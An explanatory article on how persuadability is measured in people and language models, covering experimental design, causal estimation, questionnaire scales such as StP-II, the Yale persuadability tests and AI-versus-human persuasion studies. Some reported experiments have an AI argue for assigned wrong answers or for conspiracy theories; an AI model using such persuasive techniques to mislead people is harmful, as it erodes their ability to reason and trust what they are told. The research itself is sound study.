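# Measuring how persuadable people and language models are

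## What is being measured when we ask how persuadable an audience is?

Persuadability, or susceptibility to persuasion, is how much a person's views change when someone tries to persuade them, compared with how much they would have changed anyway. The term also applies to whole audiences and, in recent research, to large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Political campaigns, advertisers and health agencies care about it because a message costs the same whether or not it persuades its reader. Psychologists have tried to measure it with questionnaires and experiments, and computer scientists have tried to infer it from what people write and click on. AI researchers now run persuasion tests on language models.

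Robin McKenna's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (2025) starts from a definition by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, on which persuasion is a deliberate and successful attempt to change someone's mental state by communicating with them, while they keep some freedom to resist. This excludes failed attempts, chance remarks that happen to change a listener's view, and attempts that move the listener in a direction the persuader didn't want. The condition about freedom separates persuasion from coercion and from manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Most measurements capture only the direction and size of the change, so they can't distinguish an eight-point shift produced by a lie from one produced by a good argument.

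Persuadability is a property of the target of persuasion, while persuasiveness is how far a message or persuader moves its targets. The two are easy to confuse because a single experiment produces one number for both. If a leaflet moves a town's voters by 7 points, that result depends on both the leaflet and the voters. A researcher has to try several leaflets on the same town to compare their persuasiveness, and send the same leaflet to several towns to compare their persuadability. Experiments that pit AI against human persuaders measure persuasiveness.

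### Belief, attitude, intention and behaviour

Researchers also have to decide whether to measure changes in attitudes, beliefs, intentions or behaviour. In *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion*, Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues define an attitude as an evaluation, such as that vaccination is good. A belief is a judgement of how likely something is to have an attribute, such as how likely the vaccine is to be safe. An intention is a willingness to act, and behaviour is the act itself, such as turning up for the injection.

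The four are loosely correlated. Albarracín and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.52 between attitudes and behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and averages between 0.44 and 0.56 for intentions and specific health behaviours. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising, across 92 studies. These figures compare people who already differ, but a persuader needs to know how much behaviour changes when someone's intention changes, and that link looks weaker. A study of swine-flu vaccination in Hong Kong, *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine*, cites a review of 47 experiments in which medium-to-large changes in intention produced only small-to-medium changes in behaviour.

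Evidence conflicts on whether the messages that change attitudes most also change behaviour most. If they do, a cheap attitude question could replace an expensive measure of behaviour. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, reviewed 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message and found that the relative effectiveness of the versions was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The most direct evidence from AI persuasion points the other way. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which language models discussed real petitions with 14,779 British adults, who could then sign with their own name and email address. In the second experiment, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But how much a version of the AI increased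 support for a petition was almost unrelated to how much it increased signing, with a correlation of 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment. In the second, a prompt telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

With only fifteen points, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55. "No correlation detected" is therefore a fairer reading than "no correlation", and O'Keefe's much larger collection should still carry considerable weight. An exploratory analysis of the petition experiments bears more directly on persuadability. Attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. A supporter has little room to agree more but may not have got round to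 signing, whereas a sceptic can become much less opposed and still not sign. If a campaign wants signatures, using an attitude question to find "the persuadable" will therefore identify roughly the people it should ignore.

Researchers still disagree about whether attitudes or intentions are worth measuring on their own. Critics argued that studies of climate messages must measure behaviour to support meaningful conclusions. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Dablander et al.* that changing behaviour is a key goal but not the only valid one. That seems right, provided nobody reports a change in intention as a change in behaviour.

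### The basic experiment

Suppose researchers ask a few thousand people how far they agree with some policy, from 0 to 100. They assign each person at random either to read a message in favour of the policy or to read something neutral, and then ask again. The people who got the message go from an average of 50 to 58. The control group, who got the neutral text, go from 50 to 51. The treatment effect of the message is

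(58 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 7 points.

The estimated effect is 7 and not 8 because people's answers drift a little even when nobody is trying to persuade them. They reconsider, answer carelessly the second time, or guess what the researcher would like to hear. The control group shows how large this drift is, so the researcher can subtract it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure. If participants had chosen what to read, those who read the message might already have been starting to favor the policy.

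The question asked before the message is not strictly necessary, because random groups start out equal on average and 58 − 51 gives the same 7. But asking it makes the estimate more precise, because people's starting points vary far more than a short message moves them, and knowing the starting points removes most of that noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, a study that asks only afterwards needs about 1,000 people, while one that asks twice needs between 200 and 600, according to earlier work cited in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025). Researchers long avoided asking twice because they feared that the first question would prime people, or commit them to an answer they would then feel bound to repeat. *Increasing Precision without Altering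 Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared the designs in six studies and found that they tended to give the same results. Jordan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13,163 Americans and found that asking twice shrinks effects consistently but slightly. They still recommend it in most cases, since the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

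*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent use of this design to compare persuaders. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, each participant rated one of ten British policy positions on three 0–100 items, had a typed conversation (median length 14 minutes), and rated the position again. The partner was either an AI or a human arguing for the position. Control participants chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Participants were not told whether their partner was human.

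The human persuaders included world-championship debaters, who chose their issues, researched them in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. Averaged over the first two experiments, the AI moved people by 13.9 points relative to the control group. The debaters moved them by 6.0 points less. After coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written, they still moved people by 4.1 points less than the AI did. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, moved people by 6.9 points, which was 5.9 less than the AI. Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' typing speed and message length, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

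The fourth experiment measured persuasion by donations instead of a rating scale. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

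Among the 2,782 people who answered the attitude questions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months. An estimate of how far people moved therefore always needs to include how long after the message it was measured, and most experiments measure only the minutes after the message.

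*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) had earlier found no such gap between AI and people. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, the average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The search ended in May 2025, so it covers models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. The studies also measured different outcomes. Some recorded attitude change, one recorded whether people followed advice in a quiz, and one asked people how effective they found the message, which Hölbling and colleagues warn can overstate real influence. Chance explains only about a quarter of the variation between results. The 2026 experiments are a better guide to how persuasive current models are in conversation.

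Neither work measures persuadability, though, only which persuader did better. A difference of 0.02 between AI and human persuaders could appear whether both had moved their readers a great deal or moved nobody. The same holds for the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the AI's lead over human persuaders held in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants, but groups with the same lead can differ in how persuadable they are. If the AI moved one group by 20 points and humans moved it by 14, while the figures for another group were 8 and 2, the lead would be 6 points in both, even though the first group was far more persuadable.

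### Why nobody can see a single person's effect

It is tempting to think that the answer is already in the data: take each participant's second rating, subtract the first and see who changed. That does not give the effect on a person. Write Y(1) for the rating someone would give after the message, and Y(0) for the rating the same person would give at the same moment without it. The effect of the message on that person is

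Y(1) − Y(0).

Each person either gets the message or does not, so the researcher can observe only one of the two ratings. *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) describes this as a missing data problem, in which observing one outcome makes it impossible to observe the other. The rating given beforehand cannot replace the missing one, because the person's view might have changed even without the message. The researcher also cannot test the same person both ways, because someone who has read a message cannot unread it.

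Averages avoid the problem because the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over a population equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0). A randomised experiment estimates the average of Y(1) from the treated group and the average of Y(0) from the controls. This is why experiments work, and why the effect they estimate directly is an average.

The central difficulty in measuring persuadability is that very different responses can produce the same average effect. An average effect of 5 points could mean that everyone moved 5 points towards the message, in which case a campaign should send it to everybody. It could also mean that one person in ten moved 50 points and the rest did not move, in which case the campaign could save nine tenths of its budget if it knew whom to address. Or half the audience may have moved 20 points towards the message while the other half moved 10 points away, in which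 case sending it to the second half does harm.

*Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) plots several such patterns that share the same average effect and gives a medical example. A doctor planning a trial expected a drug to raise survival by 25 percentage points. Each patient either survives or dies, so this figure is an average across patients. Among 1,000 patients, it might mean that the drug saves 250, or that it saves 350 and kills 100. The paper points out that the average therefore depends on who is included and is not a fixed property of the treatment. Likewise, a message that moved one audience by 7 points may move another by a different amount.

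The spread of the ratings helps a little in telling whether everyone moved slightly or a few people moved a lot. If everyone moves up 5 points, the treated group's ratings should be as spread out as the control group's, and if a random tenth moves up 50 points, they should be more spread out. But if that tenth started near the bottom of the scale, they end up near the middle of the group, and the spread may even shrink. A wider spread would also show only that some people moved more than others, not which people did.

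For yes-or-no outcomes such as signing or voting, economists use a measure that comes closer to persuadability. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) defines the persuasion rate as the share of people who act after the message among those who would not have acted without it. This excludes people who would have acted anyway, because they did not need persuading. If the message deters nobody, the rate is the treatment effect divided by the share who would not have acted without the message. Suppose a message raises signing by 10 percentage points in each of two audiences. If 10% of the first audience would have signed anyway, its persuasion rate is 10 out of 90, or about 11%. If 80% of the second would have signed anyway, its rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. The second audience's persuasion rate is more than four times the first's, even though the treatment effects are equal.

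Without the condition that nobody is put off, the rate depends on Y(1) and Y(0) jointly for the same person, and no one observes both. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) explains that the data then give only a range. The range is 11% to 22% for the first audience and 50% to 100% for the second.

### Traits as a way round

Researchers can't observe the movers directly, so they look for characteristics that might identify them, then estimate the average effect among people who share a characteristic (a conditional effect). These characteristics are often personality traits. The Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) are the broad traits that personality questionnaires most often score. Another trait, need for cognition, is the disposition to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. It matters to persuasion researchers because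 of an influential theory called the elaboration likelihood model. According to McKenna's summary of the theory, when people who are motivated and likely to weigh the merits of a message change their minds, they do so mostly through slow deliberation.

A persuadability score must be both reliable and valid. It is reliable if the same person would get about the same score next month, and valid if it measures real change of mind. Researchers can't check its validity for an individual, because the score should match that person's Y(1) − Y(0), which can't be observed. They can instead compare people with high and low scores by randomly assigning a message within each group and testing whether the treatment effect is larger among the high scorers.

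## Can a questionnaire find the people who are easily persuaded?

If high scorers on a questionnaire were reliably easier to persuade than low scorers, a campaign could identify persuadable people in five minutes, before sending them any messages and without running an experiment on every new audience. Psychologists have written several questionnaires for this purpose. The broadest is the Susceptibility to Persuasion-II scale (StP-II), which Modic, Anderson and Palomäki presented in *We will make you like our research* (2018).

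### Building StP-II

The scale began as a measure of how gullible cybercrime victims were, according to *We will make you like our research*, the Light Blue Touchpaper blog post that announced it. Its makers now offer it as a general test of persuadability. They saw a scam as a dishonest marketing offer, so they expected people to respond to swindlers for the same reasons they respond to marketing. This explains why the scale has so many statements about shopping and betting.

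Building a scale starts with an item pool, a large set of statements that might relate to the trait. Modic and colleagues took nearly 140 statements from nine existing questionnaires on subjects such as self-control, thrill-seeking and the wish to fit in. They recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, and got 779 usable sets of answers, nearly all from people born in India or the United States.

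They then dropped the statements that fitted badly with related ones and ran a factor analysis on the rest. This method groups statements using the correlations between every pair. If people who would bet a day's income on horses would also bet it on poker, but are no more likely than others to admire advertising, the analysis puts the betting statements on one factor and the advertising statements on another. It yielded ten factors, which became the ten subscales, containing 54 statements in total. The same ten factors appeared in the answers of 279 respondents whom the researchers had randomly set aside.

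| Subscale | A typical statement, paraphrased | Consistency, first sample | Consistency, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premeditation (lack of) | The future will take care of itself | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Consistency | I try to look consistent to others | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Sensation seeking | I'd like to visit strange, distant places | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Self-control (lack of) | I do fun things that are bad for me | 0.86 | 0.73 |
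| Social influence | I buy brands others will approve of | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Similarity | I go off products once they are popular (reverse-scored) | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Risk preferences | I'd bet a day's income on a match | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Attitudes to advertising | Advertising leads to better products | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Need for cognition (lack of) | I avoid situations that call for deep thought | 0.89 | 0.69 |
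| Uniqueness | I look for unusual versions of ordinary products | 0.80 | 0.68 |

In a factor analysis of people's answers, premeditation accounted for 27% of the variation, far more than any other factor. That percentage describes how the answers vary among themselves, so Light Blue Touchpaper reads too much into it by calling premeditation the strongest factor in a list of effects on persuasion. When Modic and colleagues compared the ten subscales with people's general experience of scams, premeditation was the only one that did not predict it.

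The consistency figures in the table are values of Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the statements in a scale hang together. In its standardised form it depends only on the number of statements, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

Researchers usually regard an alpha above about 0.7 as acceptable. The whole 54-item StP-II scored about 0.95 in the first sample and 0.82 in the second. But alpha rises with the number of statements, and with 54 of them a value of 0.82 requires an average correlation of only 0.08. Statements in the second sample were therefore almost unrelated on average, although those within a subscale did correlate with each other. This is what one would expect if the scale measured ten different traits, and it counts against treating the total as a measure of a single trait, persuadability. Alpha is also calculated from a single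 sitting, so it can't show whether the same person would get the same score next month.

The last step is to check the scale against an outside criterion, something it ought to predict. Modic and colleagues did this with 6,609 volunteers who found the questionnaire through the BBC Future website, of whom 71% were men and 76% had a degree. The volunteers rated how believable they had found ten kinds of scam when they first came across them, such as a lottery win by email or a flat at half the usual rent. They also reported whether they had responded and whether they had lost anything.

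People with higher StP-II scores found scams more believable, but the score explained only about 5% of the variation. Nine of the ten subscales helped predict who found at least one scam plausible, and five helped predict who responded. Once the analysis accounted for belief and response, only three were related to losing money or something else of value. Of those three, only the uniqueness subscale was statistically significant at the 5% level, and one had the opposite relationship to the one expected, with thrill-seekers losing slightly less often.

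Modic and colleagues call these links modest and say they can't yet conclude that the scale works across many contexts. Another weakness of the criterion is that respondents described their personalities and recalled up to three years of scams in the same sitting, and nobody in the study tried to persuade them of anything. A person who gets more scam emails also has more chances to fall for one, whatever their character.

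### Kaptein's scale and the influence principles

A rival questionnaire has statements that are much more directly about persuasion. Kaptein, De Ruyter and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive systems*, developed it with 215 people around six principles of influence popularised by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. According to Cialdini, people tend to return favours (reciprocity), keep to what they have said (commitment), copy others (social proof), go along with people they like (liking), defer to experts (authority) and want what is running out (scarcity). The scale gives each person a separate score for each principle, so a persuader can choose between citing a doctor's advice and citing what the neighbours do.

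*Exploring Susceptibility Measures to Persuasion* (Vargheese, Collinson and Masthoff, 2020) reprints the questionnaire's 32 statements. Some describe the principle almost directly, such as "I am very inclined to listen to authority figures". Others describe everyday situations, such as a scarcity statement about buying two bottles of a favourite shampoo when it is about to sell out.

Two studies by Kaptein's group suggest that the scores predict how people respond to persuasion. *Can you be persuaded?*, by Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues, found that susceptibility to the six principles was related to whether people complied with a request that came with a persuasive cue. In the 2012 study, 73 people received text messages for two weeks urging them to snack less. Messages chosen to fit the recipient's scores reduced snacking more than other messages did. A behavioural outcome over two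 weeks is better evidence than StP-II's scam recollections, though 73 people is a small sample for comparing several kinds of message.

The scale did much worse when Vargheese and colleagues then tested it on 302 Mechanical Turk workers. They had added statements for unity, the pull of a shared identity, which Cialdini later introduced as a seventh principle. The statements didn't separate by principle as intended, and the researchers had to drop those for authority and liking because they overlapped too much with the others. At the end of the survey, each worker saw one of seven messages, each using a different principle, that invited them to fill in an optional personality test. The choice of message affected compliance, with 64% complying after the reciprocity message and 37% after the unity message. But for all five principles that could be checked, a worker's score on the principle didn't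 predict whether they would comply with a message that used it.

The study had between 32 and 59 people per message, so it could have missed a small or moderate effect. Workers who scored high on unity, scarcity or social proof were slightly more likely to take the test, whichever message they saw. Nobody received a plain invitation, so the scale may have identified people who tend to agree to requests rather than people whom a message can persuade. Some designers build a profile from the messages a person has responded to before, instead of using a questionnaire.

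### Scores against actual changes of mind

The best test of StP-II so far comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In three experiments, 123, 128 and 420 psychology undergraduates at one American university completed the 30-item short form. Each student also answered 30 questions on science, logic, probability and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then received advice on five of the questions and answered those again. Most got the advice in a typed conversation with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, which argued for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. In the third experiment, about half saw a one-line hint instead.

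Within each experiment, StP-II scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to whether students adopted the adviser's answer. When the three experiments were pooled, the relation was clear but small. Where the adviser disagreed with the student, each additional standard deviation on the scale was associated with a 3.9 percentage point higher chance of persuasion, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1 to 7 points. The top quarter of scorers would average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, so a campaign that targeted them would reach people about 5 points more likely than average to end up agreeing.

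Most of the relation between questionnaire scores and persuasion came from need for cognition. Students who disliked effortful thinking were more easily persuaded, again by 3.9 points per standard deviation, so the three statements about need for cognition predicted as large a difference as all thirty together. Liking advertising and lacking premeditation had weaker links to persuasion, which were not significant after correcting for testing ten subscales. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic and probability were no less easily persuaded, though their initial answers were more accurate.

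A student's confidence in a particular answer mattered more. Across all four experiments (the fourth used an online sample and left out StP-II), Jones and colleagues estimate that a person who started with the right answer had an 82% chance of being talked out of it if they were 50% confident, and a 60% chance if they were 90% confident. For people who started with the wrong answer, the same rise in confidence lowered the likelihood of being talked out of it only from 83% to 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. The adviser's record could matter more still. In the third experiment, students who learned after each conversation whether the AI had been right adopted its final answer 67% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, and 21% of the time if it had been wrong in all four.

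This comparison favors confidence, because unsure people are more likely to change their answers anyway. For their main tests, Jones and colleagues assume that someone with no confidence would switch half the time without any persuasion, and someone fully confident never would. So 25% of people at 50% confidence would switch by chance, and 5% at 90%. Subtracting these from 82% and 60% leaves 57 and 55 points, almost the same. The persuasion rate, which counts only people who would not have switched anyway, still falls from 76% to 58%. Confidence is therefore a good predictor of who will end up agreeing with a persuader, but whether it is a good predictor of persuadability depends on which measure one prefers and on the assumption about chance switching, which could have been measured with a control group.

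The same gap affects the 3.9 points for StP-II. Every student in the analysis had received advice, so high scorers who changed their answers might have been persuaded, or might have changed them without any advice. The students also filled in the scale after the conversations, so being persuaded could have affected their scores. Someone who had just given in on several hard puzzles might well be readier to agree that they avoid deep thought. Giving the scale a week earlier and adding a group that reconsidered its answers without advice would deal with both problems.

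### Why personality gives such untidy answers

Psychologists have measured the Big Five traits for decades, but much of the research linking them to persuasion compares one questionnaire with another. *Personality profiles and persuasion* (Wall, Campbell and colleagues, 2019) related 316 people's personalities to how susceptible they said they were to Cialdini's principles, so it can't show whether anyone would have changed their mind.

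In *A Persuadable Type?*, Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023) asked 1,199 American Mechanical Turk workers for their views on slowing the economy to limit climate change and on free trade, using a scale from 0 to 10. Each person then read a counterargument to their own position and answered again. On each issue, about 43% moved towards the counterargument, just under half gave the same answer, and 8 or 9% moved away from it.

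The researchers had made a prediction for each of the Big Five traits and for three "dark" traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Of the eight predictions, only the one about conscientiousness held up. Conscientious people were harder to persuade, though the effect was small and reached significance only when the two issues were combined. Narcissists were easier to persuade, not harder as predicted. Among people who changed their position at all, extraverts and people high in psychopathy were more likely to switch sides and agreeable people were less likely to, all three contrary to expectation. Openness made no detectable difference.

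These results deserve less weight than the sample size suggests. The survey measured each trait with just two statements. Nai and colleagues excluded everyone whose opinion moved away from the argument, although a trait that hardens people against an argument is clearly relevant to persuadability. They also had no control group, so careless answering could produce some of the pattern. Most people reject statements about lying to get their way, so a worker who clicks at random will score unusually high on dark traits, and their two opinion ratings will differ as well. One attention check removed 19 people, but it may have missed other careless workers.

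Conscientious people rated the counterarguments as more reasonable than others did, yet they were less likely to change their minds. This hints at a deeper problem for questionnaires, because a trait that makes someone give an argument a fair hearing can also make them keep their opinion.

The social psychologist William McGuire had built a theory around this sort of conflict in 1968. He reasoned that a message changes a person's mind only if the person takes it in, which he called reception, and then accepts it, which he called yielding. In its simplest form:

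probability of change = probability of reception × probability of yielding.

Suppose that people low on some trait have a 20% chance of taking in a message and an 80% chance of accepting it if they do. For people in the middle, both chances are 50%, and for people high on the trait, they are 80% and 20%. The chance of a change of mind is then 25% for the middle group and 16% for the other two. A researcher who looked only for a straight-line relation would conclude that the trait was irrelevant.

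Changing the message can also reverse the relation. If the message is so simple that everyone has a 95% chance of understanding it, the three figures become 76%, about 48% and 19%, and the trait seems to make people much harder to persuade. If the message is difficult but so well supported that 90% of those who understand it accept it, the figures become 18%, 45% and 72%, and the same trait makes people easier to persuade.

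Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood tested the theory in a 1992 meta-analysis, *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability*. People with moderate self-esteem changed their minds more than people with low or high self-esteem, as McGuire predicted. Less intelligent people were easier to influence than more intelligent people. McGuire's theory can explain this if most of the messages were easy to follow, so that intelligence mainly affected yielding. But it can explain almost any other pattern too, because anyone can adjust the probabilities of reception and yielding after seeing the result. A fair test has to measure reception separately, for instance by asking people what the message argued.

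McGuire's reasoning also suggests that the need-for-cognition result depends on how hard the argument is to follow. Jones's students discussed short puzzles with an adviser they could question, so nearly all of them could probably follow the argument, and enjoying thinking would mostly help them resist it. With a dense leaflet on pension reform, the people who enjoy thinking might be the only ones who read far enough to be persuaded, but StP-II adds points for disliking thought in both cases.

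### Do people know how persuadable they are?

One objection to all these questionnaires is that people can't report their own susceptibility. Someone who is easily taken in may not notice it happening, and people commonly believe that advertising and propaganda work on others more than on themselves, which communication researchers call the third-person effect. Vargheese and colleagues therefore describe the subject of such studies as "self reported, perceived susceptibility". In the first of the AI experiments, what people reported differed from what they did. Students whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row, and who had been told so each time, rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, although 61% of them had just adopted its answer in their last conversation.

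The usual defence is that a scale can measure correlates of susceptibility without asking about susceptibility itself. This works well for StP-II, because none of its statements are about how easily people change their minds. A gullible person can still report accurately that they bet on horses or dislike hard thinking. The defence works less well for Kaptein's scale, where people judge how they respond to authority, friends and the behaviour of a crowd.

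But a scale made of correlates of persuasion is useful only where those correlations hold, and they seem to change with the setting. Among BBC Future readers, the wish to be unique was the best predictor of responding to scammers and the only subscale clearly linked to losing something. Among American students arguing with an AI about physics and probability, the best predictor was need for cognition. Two people can therefore get the same StP-II total from different subscales, which may matter in one setting and not in the other. Anyone who wants to use the scale for vaccination leaflets, for example, would first have to send some to randomly chosen people and see which of the scale's statements, if any, predict who is persuaded.

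## Can experiments show who changes their mind?

The most direct way to find persuadable people is to try to persuade them. Some researchers give the same people many messages and check whether those who change their views on one topic also change them on others. Others give a single message to a random half of a large sample and compare its effect across groups, such as younger and older people.

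### Ten articles and 185 students

Irving Janis and Peter Field, at Yale University, tried the many-messages approach in 1956 with 185 high-school students. Ronald Jones (1976), in *Sex Differences in Opinion Change*, describes the test in detail. Students first answered fifteen questions, three on each of five topics. They then read five short articles, one per topic, and after each article answered the three questions on its topic again. One article argued that the American civil-defence organisation should grow to 25 million people. Another predicted a cure for cancer within two years if enough scientists worked on it. The rest praised General von Hindenburg as a democratic statesman, called for less classical music on the radio, and panned a new television comedian whom Janis and Field had invented. In a second session, students read five articles arguing the opposite and answered the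 questions a third time.

Students got one point for each question on which their answer moved in the article's direction, by any amount, so scores could range from 0 to 30. In the second session, they had to move past their original answer to get the point. Otherwise, a student who had forgotten the first article and gone back to their old view would have scored. Using articles on both sides also kept political leanings from deciding the score, because a keen supporter of civil defence who found the first article easy to accept would find the second one hard.

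Students who moved on some articles tended to move on others, and Janis and Field concluded that the test reflected a general factor of persuadability. Scores on its two halves correlated at 0.69, which gives an estimated reliability of 0.81 for all ten articles together. The Spearman–Brown formula, which has the same form as the one for Cronbach's alpha, puts the average correlation between single articles at 0.81 / (10 − 9 × 0.81), or about 0.30. If responses follow a bell curve, a student who moved more than the median on one article had about a 60% chance of doing so on another, compared with 50% by chance. The full test could therefore rank students fairly well, but a student's response to one article was little help in predicting their response to the next.

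The consistency also depended on the topics. Jones repeated the test with 266 students at a Michigan high school, giving about 90 students each of three versions. Reliability was 0.76 with the original articles. The other two versions used nearly identical articles on subjects he expected to interest boys, such as the size of the army, or girls, such as the number of nurses. Reliability was 0.53 for the boys' topics and 0.63 for the girls' topics, which implies correlations between single articles of only 0.10 and 0.15. These figures are rough because the groups were small, but they don't suggest a strong trait that holds across subjects. Girls scored higher than boys overall, but only because boys scored low on the girls' topics. Jones had predicted the reverse, that boys would be easier to persuade on subjects that interested them less.

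Janis and Hovland (1959) had allowed for this in *An Overview of Persuasibility Research*. They distinguished general persuadability, which helps predict a person's response to any message, from persuadability tied to a topic, a speaker or a medium. They also warned that an apparently general factor might hold for mass media but not for conversation. The Yale test used only printed articles. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that GPT-4o moved British adults 41% further, on average, in conversation than with a 200-word message. That average doesn't show whether the same people are easily persuaded in both formats.

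The test also had no control group, so careless answering could look like persuasion. A student who answered at random every time would average 15 points out of 30, because each new answer is as likely to fall on the article's side of the original answer as on the other side. The average would be 12 if each question had five options, since some answers would stay the same. A careful student with firm opinions would score close to zero. People who are careless on one topic are probably careless on the next, which would look just like a general factor. Subtracting a point for each move away from the article would bring the random student's average to zero.

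A questionnaire filled in straight after reading can't distinguish students who were persuaded from those who are merely agreeable. A student who ticks whatever the latest article recommended gets the highest score for persuadability, even without believing it. Janis and Hovland wanted to exclude such surface conformity, and a better check for it would be to ask the same questions weeks later, in what looks like an unrelated survey.

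### Why one person's change is mostly noise

People don't give exactly the same rating twice, even when their opinion hasn't changed. Suppose each report on a 0–100 scale has a typical error of 10 points. The difference between two reports contains both errors, and independent errors add up as squares:

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points.

Suppose a message moves every reader exactly 5 points towards its position. About 36% of them will appear to have moved away from it, and about 24% will appear to have moved towards it by 15 points or more. If a campaign labelled the first group resistant and the second persuadable, the labels would reflect only measurement error, because the message had the same effect on everyone.

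If people's true effects differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, the real variance is 25 and the error variance is 200, so only 11% of the variation in observed changes is real. Changes on two different messages would correlate at just 0.11, even if each person were equally persuadable by both. By the Spearman–Brown formula, measuring a person's persuadability with a reliability of 0.80 would take 32 messages. This also makes the Yale correlation of 0.30 harder to interpret, because noise in the answers lowers it and consistent carelessness raises it.

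Noise also matters when a study reports how many people moved a long way. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. In the first study, the average shifts were similar, at 13.6 points towards belief and 12.1 points away from it. But 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Random assignment should make answering errors similar in both groups, so those errors are unlikely to explain the gap. The scale might explain part of it, because people started at about 55 on average and had more room to move down than up.

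Costello and colleagues left out a control group because earlier studies had found almost no average change without persuasion. That is reasonable for estimating an average. But individual increases and decreases can cancel out, so a small average change doesn't show how many of the 16% would have given a very different second answer anyway.

Newer datasets follow the same person through several AI conversations. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults talked to an AI model once a week for four weeks and rated, after each conversation, how much it had changed their views. Repeated ratings can separate a lasting tendency from one week's mood. But each person discussed the same topic every week, so the data can't show whether someone who yields on climate change also yields on health. The 770 were also an unusually persistent subset of the 2,644 people who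 had registered.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues on AI advice come closer to the Yale design, with five conversations per person on different questions. But because the adviser's record affected trust, a low response in the fifth conversation may reflect that record in the previous four rather than the student's character. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their beliefs after every AI message and sorted 84 people into 44 whose beliefs barely changed and 40 whose beliefs changed a lot. However, each person had only one conversation, so they might fall into the other group on another day.

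### Comparing groups instead

Since errors shrink when researchers average over many people, groups are much easier to measure than individuals. The quantity of interest is the conditional effect,

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

where E means the average, X stands for people's characteristics and x for one particular value of them. If X is age, τ(30) is the average effect of the message on 30-year-olds.

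The simplest way to estimate it is an interaction model. Let T be 1 for people who got the message and 0 for the others, and let X be 1 for people who dislike effortful thinking and 0 for those who enjoy it:

rating = a + b·T + c·X + d·T·X + error.

Suppose those who enjoy thinking average 50 without the message and 53 with it, while those who dislike thinking average 48 and 56. Then b is 3, c is −2 and d is 5. The effect is b = 3 points in the first group and b + d = 8 points in the second, so d is the difference in persuadability. The coefficient c measures only how much the two groups' opinions differ without the message.

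Marketers often use uplift models, which can handle many characteristics at once. A common version trains one model to predict the outcome for people who got the message and another for people who didn't, then subtracts the second prediction from the first. Suppose one customer's chance of buying is 80% without an advert and 82% with it, while another's is 10% without and 20% with. An uplift model would rank the second customer higher, while an ordinary sales model would favour the first. The drawback is that each prediction has its own error, and the difference between the two predictions may be smaller than either error.

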